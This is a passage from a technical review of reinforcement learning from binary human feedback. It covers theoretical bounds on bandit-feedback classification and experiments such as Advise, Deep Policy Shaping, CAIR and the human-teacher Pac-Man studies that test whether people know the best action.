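Raman, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback*, worked out when a learner can cope with an unlimited number of possible answers. Their learner has a set of candidate rules and faces a sequence of situations chosen to be as awkward as possible. It names an answer each time and hears only whether the answer was exactly right. It can bring its rate of excess mistakes down to zero only if the candidate rules allow a bounded number of answers in each situation. (The set must also be simple enough to learn for someone who hears the right answers.)

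Suppose a car should brake in proportion to how fast it is closing on a lorry, but the constant of proportionality is unknown. One demonstration of the correct braking reveals the constant, and the car makes no more mistakes. If the car is told only whether each action was right or wrong, it could guess forever without finding the exact constant.

The separate tallies in Advise have this problem even if a designer divides the range into cells. Suppose a person gives the seven-joint arm a million labels in the same posture, each on a randomly chosen movement. Only about 23 pairs of labels would fall in the same cell. Nearly every tally would be +1, −1 or 0, so the person's mistakes would hardly ever average out. An agent that already favours certain movements would repeat them more often but learn little about the others.

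A learner can get more from each "no" by extending it to similar actions. How far it can safely do so depends on the teacher's tolerance. If she accepts anything within 0.5 of the ideal, a "no" to 1.3 means that the ideal lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.8, which removes a sixth of the possibilities. If she accepts only the ideal itself, the learner cannot safely extend the "no" to any other action. A strict teacher's answers are therefore much less informative than a tolerant one's, even if both know the best action perfectly.

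### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Learning theorists have studied this problem in the form of multiclass classification, in which a learner assigns each input to one of $k$ classes. For the car, the input is a state and the classes are the acceleration cells. They compare a learner that is told the right class after every guess with one that is told only whether its guess was right. The ratio of the two learners' worst-case mistake counts measures how much the poorer feedback increases mistakes.

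Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that learning from yes-or-no labels instead of correct answers multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by at most $8k \log k$ for $k$ actions, if one of the learner's candidate rules is always right. Long later improved this factor to roughly $k \ln k$ for large $k$, which is about 102 for 30 cells, and claimed that no better general bound exists for a learner that doesn't randomise. Geneson (2021), in *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*, found that the proof of this claim used a false lemma, and repaired it. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that the factor is proportional to $k$ if the learner can guess at random.

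These are worst cases, and driving is unlike the problems that produce them. Daniely and Halbertal prove a lower bound of $(k-1)/2$ by allowing every possible assignment of classes to inputs, so nothing learned about one input helps with another. For 30 cells the bound is 14.5, because the learner essentially repeats the search from the counting example in every state. The hard problems in Geneson's proof use remainders after division by a prime number, so a small change in the input can move the right answer from one end of the list to the other. In driving, by contrast, a car that should brake at 1.3 behind one lorry should brake at nearly 1.3 behind a lorry one metre further away.

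People also make mistakes, and there may be no candidate rule that fits all their labels. Theorists then count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best candidate rule would. Daniely and Halbertal show that yes-or-no feedback multiplies this excess by at most $\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors. The excess per round shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so these guarantees still require about $k$ times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

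Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, showed that learning from yes-or-no labels can take hardly more examples than learning from the correct answers when the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner needs very high accuracy. Their algorithm needs on the order of $K^9 + 1/\varepsilon^2$ labels for $K$ classes, compared with $K/\varepsilon^2$ for simple random guessing. With 30 cells, $K^9$ is about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Constants aside, their guarantee therefore beats random guessing only if the car's excess error must stay below about one situation in 800,000, and no human trainer will supply enough labels for that.

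All these theorems concern the number of labels, not the effort each one takes. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a proposed answer can be easier than supplying the right one from a long list. A passenger who has never driven can say whether the car braked well but could not name the right deceleration. The extra labels that yes-or-no feedback requires matter most when the person could have given the right answer with little extra effort.

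### Flat ground around the best action

Finer cells also make each label less reliable. As the car's acceleration passes the best value $a^*$, the action value stops rising and begins to fall. If it changes smoothly, its slope is zero at that point, and the loss nearby is roughly proportional to the square of the error:

$$Q(a^*) - Q(a) \approx c\,(a - a^*)^2$$

An acceleration half as far from the best one loses only a quarter as much reward, so a person judging it has correspondingly less evidence that it is worse than the best.

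A simple model shows how many labels this takes. Suppose the person's impression of an action equals its true value plus a random error from a bell curve, and she says yes whenever the impression reaches a fixed standard. Value is measured in units such that an acceleration 1 metre per second squared away from the best one is worth 1 unit less. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 unit and her standard is 1 unit below the value of the best action, she says yes to the best acceleration 84 percent of the time.

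| Error in acceleration | Loss | Rate of yes | Labels on each action needed to tell it from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 77% | 180 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 83% | 3,100 |

The last column shows roughly how many labels the learner needs on each of the two actions to pick the better one 95 percent of the time. The gap between the two actions' rates of yes answers shrinks with the square of the error, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving a small error multiplies the number needed by about $2^4 = 16$.

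By the same calculation, an error of 0.25 takes thousands of labels to detect but causes only a sixteenth of the loss that an error of 1 does. A designer who cares about the loss rather than the exact acceleration needs four times as many labels to halve it. The argument also assumes that the action value changes smoothly with the action. If braking slightly less means hitting the lorry, the value drops sharply, and a person who sees the outcome can easily tell the two actions apart.

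Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind for comparisons. Their learner looks for the lowest point of an unknown function $f$, which here would be the loss, by asking which of two settings is better. The feedback resembles a label on the advantage reading. They assume that the answer is correct with probability at least

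$$\tfrac12 + \min\{\delta_0,\; \mu\,|f(y) - f(x)|^{\kappa-1}\}$$

The constants $\delta_0$ and $\mu$ describe how good the judge is, and the exponent $\kappa$ describes how reliability changes as the settings get closer. If $\kappa = 1$, close comparisons are as reliable as easy ones, and the learner's loss can shrink exponentially as answers accumulate. If $\kappa = 2$, reliability falls in proportion to the difference in loss. This happens when the judge's errors follow a bell curve, which psychologists have long used to model how people compare things.

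For $\kappa = 2$, with $n$ controls and $T$ answers, no method can guarantee an expected loss below the order of $\sqrt{n/T}$. The distance from the best setting then shrinks only as $(n/T)^{1/4}$, which again means that halving the distance takes 16 times as many answers. The proof applies when there are at least eight controls and the function curves upwards everywhere without sudden changes of slope. Jamieson and colleagues also give an algorithm whose loss falls at the same rate in $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. Numerical scores with bell-curve errors cannot improve on this rate, but with noisy reports of the slope the loss falls as $1/T$, so halving the distance takes only four times as many reports.

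The lower limit relies on a restriction that a trainer could sometimes avoid. In the proof, the region in which the learner may ask questions shrinks as $T$ grows, so it can compare only settings that are almost equally good. A car, however, can try accelerations that are clearly too high and clearly too low. Suppose, in the model behind the table, that the car's current guess is 0.25 below the ideal and it tries accelerations 1 above and 1 below that guess. The person says yes to the higher one 67 percent of the time and to the lower one 29 percent of the time. About eight labels on each, instead of thousands, are then enough to tell which way to move the guess, and halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

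This relies on the assumption that the loss rises equally on both sides of the ideal. But on a motorway, braking too gently behind a lorry is much worse than braking too hard. The midpoint between "clearly too little" and "clearly too much" would then differ from the best acceleration, and more labels would not correct the error. The extra trials also have to be safe.

### Labelling good actions instead of the best one

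Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a much more favourable result by changing what a yes means. They assume that every action in every state is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0, and that several actions in a state may be good. The person says whether an action is good, and sometimes errs. A planning algorithm then finds the behaviour that collects the most reward over time, so the person doesn't have to work out which action is best in the long run.

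The agent first explores without any reward and stores the state-action pairs it meets. The learner has a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that might describe the person's answers, each giving a probability of yes for every pair. It selects the pairs on which the functions disagree most, taking into account the pairs it has already selected, and sends the whole batch to the person. It then fits a function to her answers and treats a pair as good if the predicted probability of yes is above one half. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most on the order of

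$$\frac{H \cdot \dim(\mathcal{F})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\dim(\mathcal{F})$ measures how rich the set of functions is. For weighted sums of $d$ features of a state and action, this dimension is at most proportional to $d$. The margin $\Delta$ measures the person's reliability: her probability of saying yes must differ from one half by more than $\Delta$ for every state-action pair. If she is right at least 80 percent of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.3. If she is right only 55 percent of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.05, and the bound is 36 times as large.

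Neither the number of actions nor the desired accuracy of the final policy appears in this bound. Accuracy doesn't appear because the learner, with high probability, recovers the reward of every stored pair exactly, so any remaining error comes from limited exploration. The number of actions does appear in the bound on exploration. When the environment also follows a linear model, that bound grows with the square of the number of actions, which is 810,000 for the car's 900 cells. But at least in a simulator, exploration takes the agent's time rather than the person's.

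In Kong and Yang's simulations on a small task with a linear reward, their method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the optimal policy, while a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200. The margin $\Delta$ mattered, as predicted. With a fixed number of labels, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as $\Delta$ rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

A continuous action space can violate the margin assumption. Suppose an acceleration of 1 is good, an acceleration of 3 is bad, and the person's probability of saying yes changes continuously between them. At some acceleration in between, that probability must equal one half, so the margin there is zero. Kong and Yang mention that their framework also works under a weaker condition on the noise, but the bound above needs the margin. The bound applies more naturally to a finite list of clearly distinct actions, or to a task in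 which the person never has to label borderline actions.

### Smoothness, starting policies and tolerance

The search through $2 \times 10^{10}$ cells assumes that the learner knows nothing about how movements relate to one another. If the values of the movements form a smooth hill with a single peak, the learner can fit a curved surface to the labels. For a single state, a quadratic surface over seven joints has only 36 coefficients to estimate. The algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues doesn't require the surface to be quadratic. For a fixed target loss, the number of comparisons in its guarantee grows with the cube of the number of controls, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from one joint to seven multiplies this number by 343, but multiplies the number of cells by $30^6$, or 729 million.

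A good starting policy also shortens the search. If imitating a demonstration has narrowed each of the seven joints to four neighbouring cells, $4^7 = 16{,}384$ combinations remain. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* that the number of labels a learner needs grows with the number of alternatives it still has to rule out, added up over the situations it must learn separately. Their algorithm learns a list of candidates for each situation, halves the list at each stage and guesses only from what remains. A learner that begins with a short list can skip the stages that need the most labels, but it will never find the right movement if the list doesn't include it.

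The designer can also start with a few complete policies. Suppose there are 20 styles of driving and one of them is always right. Each no eliminates every style that would have chosen the rejected action, so a car that always follows one of the remaining styles gets at most 19 noes, even if the styles choose from infinitely many accelerations. If no style is perfect, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best style need not depend on the number of actions either. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* that these extra mistakes can be limited to about the number of styles plus the square root of the number of rounds.

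If a person accepts any acceleration within 0.5 metres per second squared of the ideal, they approve one sixth of the range, so the car needs to try at most six values, spaced one metre per second squared apart, to find an acceptable one. With the same relative tolerance on every joint, the arm has $6^7$, or about 280,000, combinations. That is far fewer than 20 billion but still too many for a person to label, because tolerance reduces the number of options per joint without changing the exponent, which is the number of joints.

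When several actions are acceptable, yes-or-no labels can even be better than demonstrations. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Put in terms of driving, a car can hold speed, brake or change lanes. In most of the tasks it might face, holding speed is always acceptable, and so is one of the other two actions, depending on the situation. In one exceptional task, braking and changing lanes are always acceptable and holding speed never is. The car asks once whether holding speed was right. After a yes it can always hold speed, and after a no it can always brake, without making a mistake. If it learns instead from a demonstrator who happens never to hold speed, it cannot tell which kind of task it is in, and may have to learn separately in each situation whether to brake or change lanes. The paper also proves that, for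 a finite list of actions, yes-or-no labels are enough to learn any set of tasks that could be learned by seeing all the acceptable actions, although its bound on the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of actions.

A good starting policy and a generous tolerance help most in combination. If the arm's starting policy produces a movement that the person accepts, and the learner knows how far her tolerance extends on each joint, it can vary one joint at a time to find where her answer changes from yes to no. The ideal setting for each joint lies within a sixth of the joint's range, or five of the original cells, of an accepted setting, and each further question halves that interval. Three questions per joint, 21 in all, locate the ideal movement to within one cell, compared with the 35 needed to find it from scratch with answers of "more" or "less". But a real person's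 answers are least consistent near the edge of what she accepts, so in practice the learner would have to ask each question several times.

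## Experiments with simulated teachers

Most results on yes-or-no labels come from experiments in which a program gives the labels, mainly because people are too slow. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games and averaged 500 runs of 300 games each to draw each learning curve. At ten seconds a game, a person would have to watch for more than 400 hours for one curve. *CueLearner* (2025), which presents a method for learning from relative feedback, calls human annotators impractical for so many experiments and random seeds, and uses them only in a final test with a real robot.

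Simulated teachers come in two kinds. An oracle holds a list of best actions or an already trained policy, and it returns yes when the learner's action matches the best one or is close to it in value. A heuristic teacher follows a simple rule that a person might also follow, such as returning yes whenever a robot pushes a ball. The oracle satisfies the best-action assumption by construction, whereas the heuristic teacher has no access to the best action, so its successes are more direct evidence about whether a human teacher needs to know it.

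### Advise with fewer and worse labels

The two games were Pac-Man and Frogger. Griffith and colleagues' version of Pac-Man has a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and the agent can move in four directions. Frogger has a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards, and the agent can also stay where it is. The experiments varied how often the hand-labelled oracle gave feedback and how often that feedback was correct.

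The scores below show the gain over the same agent learning from the game's points alone, as a share of the maximum possible reward. A score of 0 means the labels made no difference. The last two columns are for an agent that adds the labels to its reward.

| Actions labelled | Labels correct | Advise, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Labels as reward, Pac-Man | Labels as reward, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
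| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.00 |

(The published table prints the settings of the second and fourth rows under each other's names, but the discussion around it shows which is which.)

Labelling only one action in ten, but always correctly, helped far more than labelling every action with 55 percent accuracy. A yes or no that is right 55 percent of the time carries at most 0.007 bits, while the correct labels provide up to 0.1 bits per action, averaged over all actions. The setting in the third row provides up to 0.14 bits per action and did about as well as the one in the second. An unsure trainer should therefore give no label rather than guess, which supports including a "not sure" button like the one in FRESH.

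Using labels as reward also brought back the circling problem. In Frogger, labels worth more than one point could trap the agent in endless loops when they were rare or wrong. In Pac-Man, the agent shuttled between two squares until the ghost came near.

Action biasing, which uses the labels as a bonus only when choosing an action, outscored Advise in one Pac-Man setting, 0.25 to 0.13. Griffith and colleagues also put the other methods at a disadvantage by tuning them for perfect labels and keeping those settings for less accurate ones. When they varied the size of action biasing's bonus, large bonuses worked well with labels that were 80 percent correct, but it was best to ignore the labels when only 55 percent were correct.

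Advise needs an estimate of the teacher's consistency, and the first experiments gave it the true value. In a later test, 80 percent of the labels were correct. With the estimate set to 55 percent, the agent learned barely faster than it would have without labels. Setting it to 100 percent sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating the teacher's consistency can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

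Griffith and colleagues also built a larger version of Frogger, with four cars on a six-by-six grid and 33,360 states, too many to label by hand. To simulate a teacher, they had a program learn the game from its points over 50,000 games, repeated this 500 times, and took the highest-valued action in each state as the correct one. Advise still learned faster than the agent without labels, while the three methods compared with it, using settings tuned for the smaller game, made almost no difference. However, creating the simulated teacher took 25 million games of practice.

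### Deep Policy Shaping

The separate tallies in Advise don't help when states never recur. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) replaced them with a neural network that generalises from labelled states to new ones. In this method, called Deep Policy Shaping, the network gives each action its own probability of being right. These probabilities need not sum to 1, so several actions can be right in the same state.

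The training loss takes the teacher's errors into account. If the network gives an action a probability $y$ of being right, and the teacher's labels are correct with probability $C$, the losses after a yes and a no are

$$-\log\big(Cy + (1-C)(1-y)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log\big((1-C)y + C(1-y)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives an action a 99 percent probability of being right and the teacher says no. An ordinary classifier would have a loss of 4.6. With $C = 0.75$ the loss is only 1.4, because it accounts for the chance that the label is wrong. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those it has learned from reward, as in Advise, and the labels have less influence as training goes on.

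Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its tip to a target. The arm's angles and speeds are continuous. The standard task also accepts any torque within a range at each joint, but Deep Policy Shaping chose from only five actions: do nothing, or apply a fixed torque clockwise or anticlockwise at one of the joints. The arm earned a reward of 1 for each step on which its tip was within 0.015 of the target, and each attempt lasted 50 steps.

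According to a longer account, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, the oracle was a deep Q-network that had already learned the task. It approved any action worth at least 97.5 percent as much as the best one. That tolerance may be wide. With a discount factor of 0.99, wasting one step delays the arm's reward by a step and lowers the value by about 1 percent. The oracle could therefore have approved almost any action when the arm was far from the target. It can't have done so everywhere, because its labels helped.

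The baselines were a deep Q-network trained without labels and DQN-TAMER, a method by Arakawa and colleagues that combines reward and predicted verdicts to choose actions. The table shows the change in area under the learning curve relative to the network without labels. This area measures the reward collected throughout training.

| Labels correct | Deep Policy Shaping, average of 100 settings | DQN-TAMER, average of 100 settings | Deep Policy Shaping, best of 10 | DQN-TAMER, best of 10 |
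|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

A "setting" here is a random choice of technical parameters, such as the learning rate of the network that learns from labels. The averages are a better guide to practice than the results for the best settings, since few people would train a robot ten times to find the best setting. Among the averages, only the 16 percent gain and the 6 percent loss were statistically significant compared with the network without labels. The results for the best settings are also inflated, because Wei and colleagues chose each best setting using the same runs they then reported. DQN-TAMER even appears to do better with 60 percent correct labels than with 75 percent, so luck probably explains some of these differences.

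Deep Policy Shaping also received the true value of $C$ in every test. Wei and colleagues left the effect of a wrong estimate of $C$ for future work.

### Three teachers with the same error rate

Three people could each give correct labels 75 percent of the time but make different kinds of mistakes. The first errs at random on any question. The second is always right when one action is clearly better, but guesses on the half of the questions where the actions are almost equally good. The third is firmly mistaken about what to do in a quarter of the situations.

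Wei and colleagues simulated the first person by flipping labels with the same probability for every state and action. The second person makes the kind of errors described in the objection about small changes in speed. She errs when the wrong choice is only slightly worse, so an agent she trains could do better than the table suggests. The third person's agent could do worse, because repeating her labels only reinforces the mistake. A simulated teacher could easily imitate the second or third person, for example by making errors more likely as the difference in value shrinks, but neither Griffith and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tried this.

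An agent's success in learning from an oracle is no evidence that people know the best action, whatever the oracle's error rate. Failure would have been more informative, because it would have meant that yes-or-no feedback wasn't enough even from a perfect judge.

### Binary labels for continuous actions

In *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces*, Vien, Ertel and Chung (2013) extended TAMER to continuous actions and called the new method ACTAMER. They report that a human, not a program, trained the agent with positive and negative feedback. The tasks were Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and Cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole. Both have a single control, a push to the left or right, and well-known versions in which the agent chooses from only two or three pushes. These experiments therefore show that a person can train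 an agent with continuous actions in tasks that don't require fine choices between them.

Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, took on harder tasks with a method called CAIR (Continuous Action-space Interactive Reinforcement learning). It runs two copies of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that maximises reward while keeping its behaviour as varied as possible. One copy learns only from the teacher's +1 and −1, and the other only from the environment's reward. Each describes its preferred action by a bell curve with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. CAIR acts on a blend of the two centres:

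$$\mu = w\,\mu_{\text{teach}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{env}}, \qquad w = \min\big(\tanh(\text{KL}),\; w_{\max}\big)$$

The weight $w$ depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CAIR uses the reward learner's spread $\sigma$ for both distributions, so for a single control the divergence is $(\mu_{\text{teach}} - \mu_{\text{env}})^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Tanh maps this value to the range from 0 to 1, and $w_{\max}$ limits how much the agent trusts the teacher.

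Suppose a car's reward learner prefers an acceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared, with a spread of 0.5, and the cap is 0.6. These numbers are also invented.

| Label learner prefers | Weight on the label learner | Blended acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| 1.8 | 0.46 | 1.53 |
| 3.3 | 0.60 (the cap) | 2.50 |

The labels have a large effect when the two learners disagree strongly and almost none when they nearly agree. This suits a teacher who can tell good driving from bad but can't tell whether an action of 1.3 is better than one of 1.4.

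The formula has weaknesses, however. The weight it gives a disagreement depends on the reward learner's spread. Once the reward learner becomes more certain and its spread falls to 0.1, a disagreement of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.02, so the labels start to interfere with fine adjustments just as the reward learner becomes able to make them. Blending two sensible actions can also produce a bad one. If one learner would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the car may drive straight into it.

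### The robot that pushes and the robot that walks

In the first CAIR experiment, a simulated robot had to push a ball to any of four goals in the corners. The reward was 0 while the ball was at a goal and −1 otherwise, so the robot learned nothing from the reward until it first got the ball there. The simulated teacher's feedback was yes when the robot pushed the ball and no when it didn't. CAIR reached a 50 percent success rate in about 25 minutes and did much better than the standard algorithms, including one that ran six learners in parallel. Sheidlower and colleagues don't report how many labels this took, and they present only the best of the heuristic teachers they tried.

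This teacher doesn't know the best action. It approves of a push in the wrong direction and disapproves when the robot leaves the ball resting at a goal. An agent that learned from these labels alone would have an incentive to push the ball around forever. The robot learns to reach the ball from the labels, then learns where to push it and when to stop from the environment's reward. Yes-or-no labels can therefore help in a continuous action space even if the teacher cannot judge fine differences, provided that a reward formula supplies the precision. This offers little to trainers who turned to human feedback because they couldn't write such a formula.

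In the second task, the agent controlled a two-legged walker by applying torque to its joints. The task's reward already gave steady guidance, with points for distance travelled, a penalty for crashing and a small penalty for torque. The teacher said yes only when the walker was moving forward fast enough for a person to notice, had not fallen and had one leg off the ground. Sheidlower and colleagues added the speed condition because an observer may be unable to tell, over a very short time, whether the walker is advancing or falling.

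CAIR took an early lead on this task, but some of the standard algorithms later overtook it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect that the teacher helped the walker start walking but then had nothing more to teach, since it said yes to nearly everything once the walker moved steadily. If every label is yes, the label learner has no basis for preferring one gait to another, yet the blending formula still gives weight to its preferences. A teacher whose standard rose with the walker's skill, as advantage-based COACH assumes, might have preserved the lead. Sheidlower and colleagues also argue that CAIR can still learn an optimal policy if the teacher stops engaging, because the two learners are separate. The agent would presumably also have to drop the label learner, or its old preferences would keep influencing the blend.

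To compare CAIR with DQN-TAMER, Sheidlower and colleagues had to divide the pushing robot's actions into discrete steps. They gave DQN-TAMER a perfect oracle, a fully trained agent that gave positive feedback when the learner's action matched its own. In one version the oracle gave feedback at every step, which no person could do without slowing the robot down considerably. CAIR still eventually overtook DQN-TAMER, despite having a crude teacher.

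Sheidlower and colleagues attribute this to the limited precision of discrete actions. They may be right, but the two methods also differ in how they learn and how they combine labels with reward. Running CAIR on the same discrete actions would have separated these explanations. DQN-TAMER was also trained with a simple teacher that approved of pushing and of having the ball at a goal. It ended up little better than an agent acting at random, so CAIR's advantage can't come from easy labels alone.

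These experiments involved no human teachers, and Sheidlower and colleagues write that CAIR still has to be tested with them. They planned to let people give "toggle feedback", in which a yes stands until the person changes it to a no. A longer paper on the method, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, appeared later in 2022. Sheidlower's curriculum vitae describes an online study from the same project, in which people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk gave good-or-bad feedback while a simulated robot learned. According to this summary, the method outperformed both standard reinforcement learning and earlier interactive methods. The study belongs with the longer paper, since the shorter one lists human tests as future work. The summary gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how well people taught.

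### Choosing when to ask

If labels are hard to get, the agent might ask only when it needs help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested such a rule, SPARQ, on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube. The agent asks when its performance drops or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has questions left in its budget and has waited long enough since the last one.

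| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 27% |
| At random | 100% | 13% |
| By the SPARQ rule | 100% | 13% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions without reducing success, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The agent sees the cube's position and has to output a position for the gripper, so the best action is to output the cube's position. With a question at every step, the agent used 1.33 questions per success, so a typical attempt took one or two steps.

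SPARQ has a continuous action space, but when its agent asks for help, the oracle supplies an action for the arm to carry out instead of answering yes or no. The experiment is therefore evidence about the timing of corrections. An agent that relied on binary labels would probably need more answers, and might benefit more from good timing.

### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Several newer systems for continuous robot control still use yes-or-no feedback, but apply it to something other than a single action. In *PAKT* (2026), a person can take over the robot with a hand-held controller or by moving the arm itself, and a trained classifier provides the binary reward by judging whether the task has succeeded. In *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people likewise give demonstrations and corrections, and confirm that a task is complete. In *ARM* (2026), annotators compare two moments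 in a recording and mark whether the robot has progressed, regressed or stood still. A model trained on their answers labels the remaining recordings.

Binary ratings are still in use. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as quick and easy to give, but notes that they require more queries because each rating contains so little information. Its experiment compares ratings that the system requests with ratings that people volunteer.

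Brain signals provide the closest recent counterpart to a label on each action. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder uses electrical activity from a person's scalp to estimate the probability that she perceives the robot's current action as a mistake. The robot, an arm with continuous actions, adds this estimate to a sparse reward. Its average success rate was 22 percent without the brain signal, 37 percent when the signal had a weight of 0.3, and 14 percent at a weight of 0.5. The standard deviations were 32 to 45 percentage points, so much of the difference may be due to chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) found the best results at a weight of 0.7, and cautions that the right weight may depend on the task and the decoder's reliability.

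## Experiments with human teachers: do people know the best action?

The best-action assumption covers three abilities, and people often have some without the others. They may be able to perform the task, name the best action in a given situation, or only recognise a bad action once they see it. A passenger without a driving licence could not steer the car past the lorry and might never think of changing lanes, but she would notice at once if the car sped up towards the lorry's bumper. FRESH and the strict formula in Advise rely on the second ability, naming the best action. Few experiments measure these abilities separately, so one mostly has to infer them from how well the agents learned.

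### Bowling and Skiing

The assumption looks strongest in the two Atari games on which Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH. They assumed only that the trainer could follow the game once an expert had explained it. The trainer first labelled recordings of 100 games that the program had played at random, starting with the highest-scoring, and gave 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing. Once the program started to learn, the trainer labelled more recordings after every 30 games. The trainer could slow the playback, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of a recording.

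In Bowling, the agent averaged 187 points, 21 percent more than a human expert. A deep Q-network without labels averaged 70.5. In Skiing, the agent scored −4,400, the same as the expert, and programs without labels again did badly. Most of the improvement came from the labels on actions. When Xiao and colleagues used only these labels in Bowling, the agent still beat the expert and did only slightly worse than when it also had labels on screens. With labels on screens alone, it never reached a high score.

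An agent that beats a human expert suggests that people can judge this game better than they can play it. FRESH also learned from the game's own points, so its result can't be due to the labels alone, and in Skiing the full method did better than a policy that only followed the network trained on the labels. But Xiao and colleagues report that Deep TAMER, which learned from a person's scores without the game's points, averaged about 180 in Bowling. People may judge better than they play partly because labeling slowed recordings doesn't require quick reflexes.

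An experiment with only four actions cannot distinguish knowing the best action from recognising bad ones. A trainer who can tell that three of the four actions in Bowling are bad has also found the best one. In the motorway example, she would have to rule out 440 of the 441 combinations of acceleration and steering. Most of the labels in Xiao and colleagues' experiments were "bad", so the network learned mainly from trainers recognising mistakes.

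The trainers also didn't have to judge amounts. A Bowling player moves to the right release point with a series of "up" and "down" presses, so a trainer has to see whether the player is moving the right way and when to stop. For the car, the equivalent is judging whether it should go faster or slower, which is much easier than choosing between accelerations of 1.3 and 1.8. Trainers could also press "not sure", which removed the hardest cases from the data. The results therefore show that people know the best of a few actions often enough to teach these games, but not that they know it in every state.

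### Several ways to win at Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with simulated teachers. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested it with 26 volunteers from their campus in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). The volunteers each played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised labelling on one video, and then labelled two five-minute videos. They pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and Pac-Man stood still after every action to give them time to decide.

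An oracle labelled the same two videos, approving an action only if one particular policy that always won would have chosen it. Cederborg and colleagues then gave each set of labels to a learner that used the looser Advise formula, which allows several right actions in a state, with $C$ set to 0.7. Winning added 500 points and dying subtracted 500, with small adjustments for food and time. Since the learner eventually mastered both boards even without labels, they compared the sets of labels by its average score over its first 1,000 games.

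| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, asked for "correct" or "bad" | 462 | 413 |
| People, told to press "correct" only if sure the action was best | 447 | 371 |
| People, told to press "correct" if the action was reasonably good | 459 | 410 |

With the simple instructions, people's labels raised the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, while the oracle's raised it by 18 on each. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to do better. They found that it had marked winning moves as bad because its own policy won in a different way. A person who approves of any sensible move doesn't make that mistake. People's labels in this game didn't fit the best-action assumption, and the learner did better as a result.

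The last two rows of the table come from a second round, in which the volunteers labelled mirror images of the same videos so that they would not recognise the situations. Thirteen people received the strict instruction and thirteen the tolerant one. The strict group's labels were about as useful as the oracle's. This fits the idea that asking for the best action loses useful approval of other good actions, but another difference between the instructions could also have caused the result. The strict group was told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, while the tolerant group was told that silence meant it could have done better.

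The published margins of error for the human labels, between 1 and 6 points, are also too narrow to indicate how other teachers would do. Cederborg and colleagues ran the learner 30 times on each person's labels and treated every run as a separate observation, which gave 780 data points from 26 people. Repeated runs on the same person's labels show how much the learner's results vary by chance, but not how much teachers differ.

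Cederborg and colleagues conclude that Advise's assumptions about people are reasonable, and their results support this for the looser formula. They did not test the strict formula, which would have counted each yes against every other winning move. They also recorded how well each volunteer played, which could have helped show whether good judges are good players, but they used this to make the two groups similar.

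### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man experiment gave no label for about 30 percent of the actions, even though the game waited for them. Someone who gives no label may be satisfied, unsure or distracted. A "not sure" button like the one in FRESH at least distinguishes being unsure from the other two reasons.

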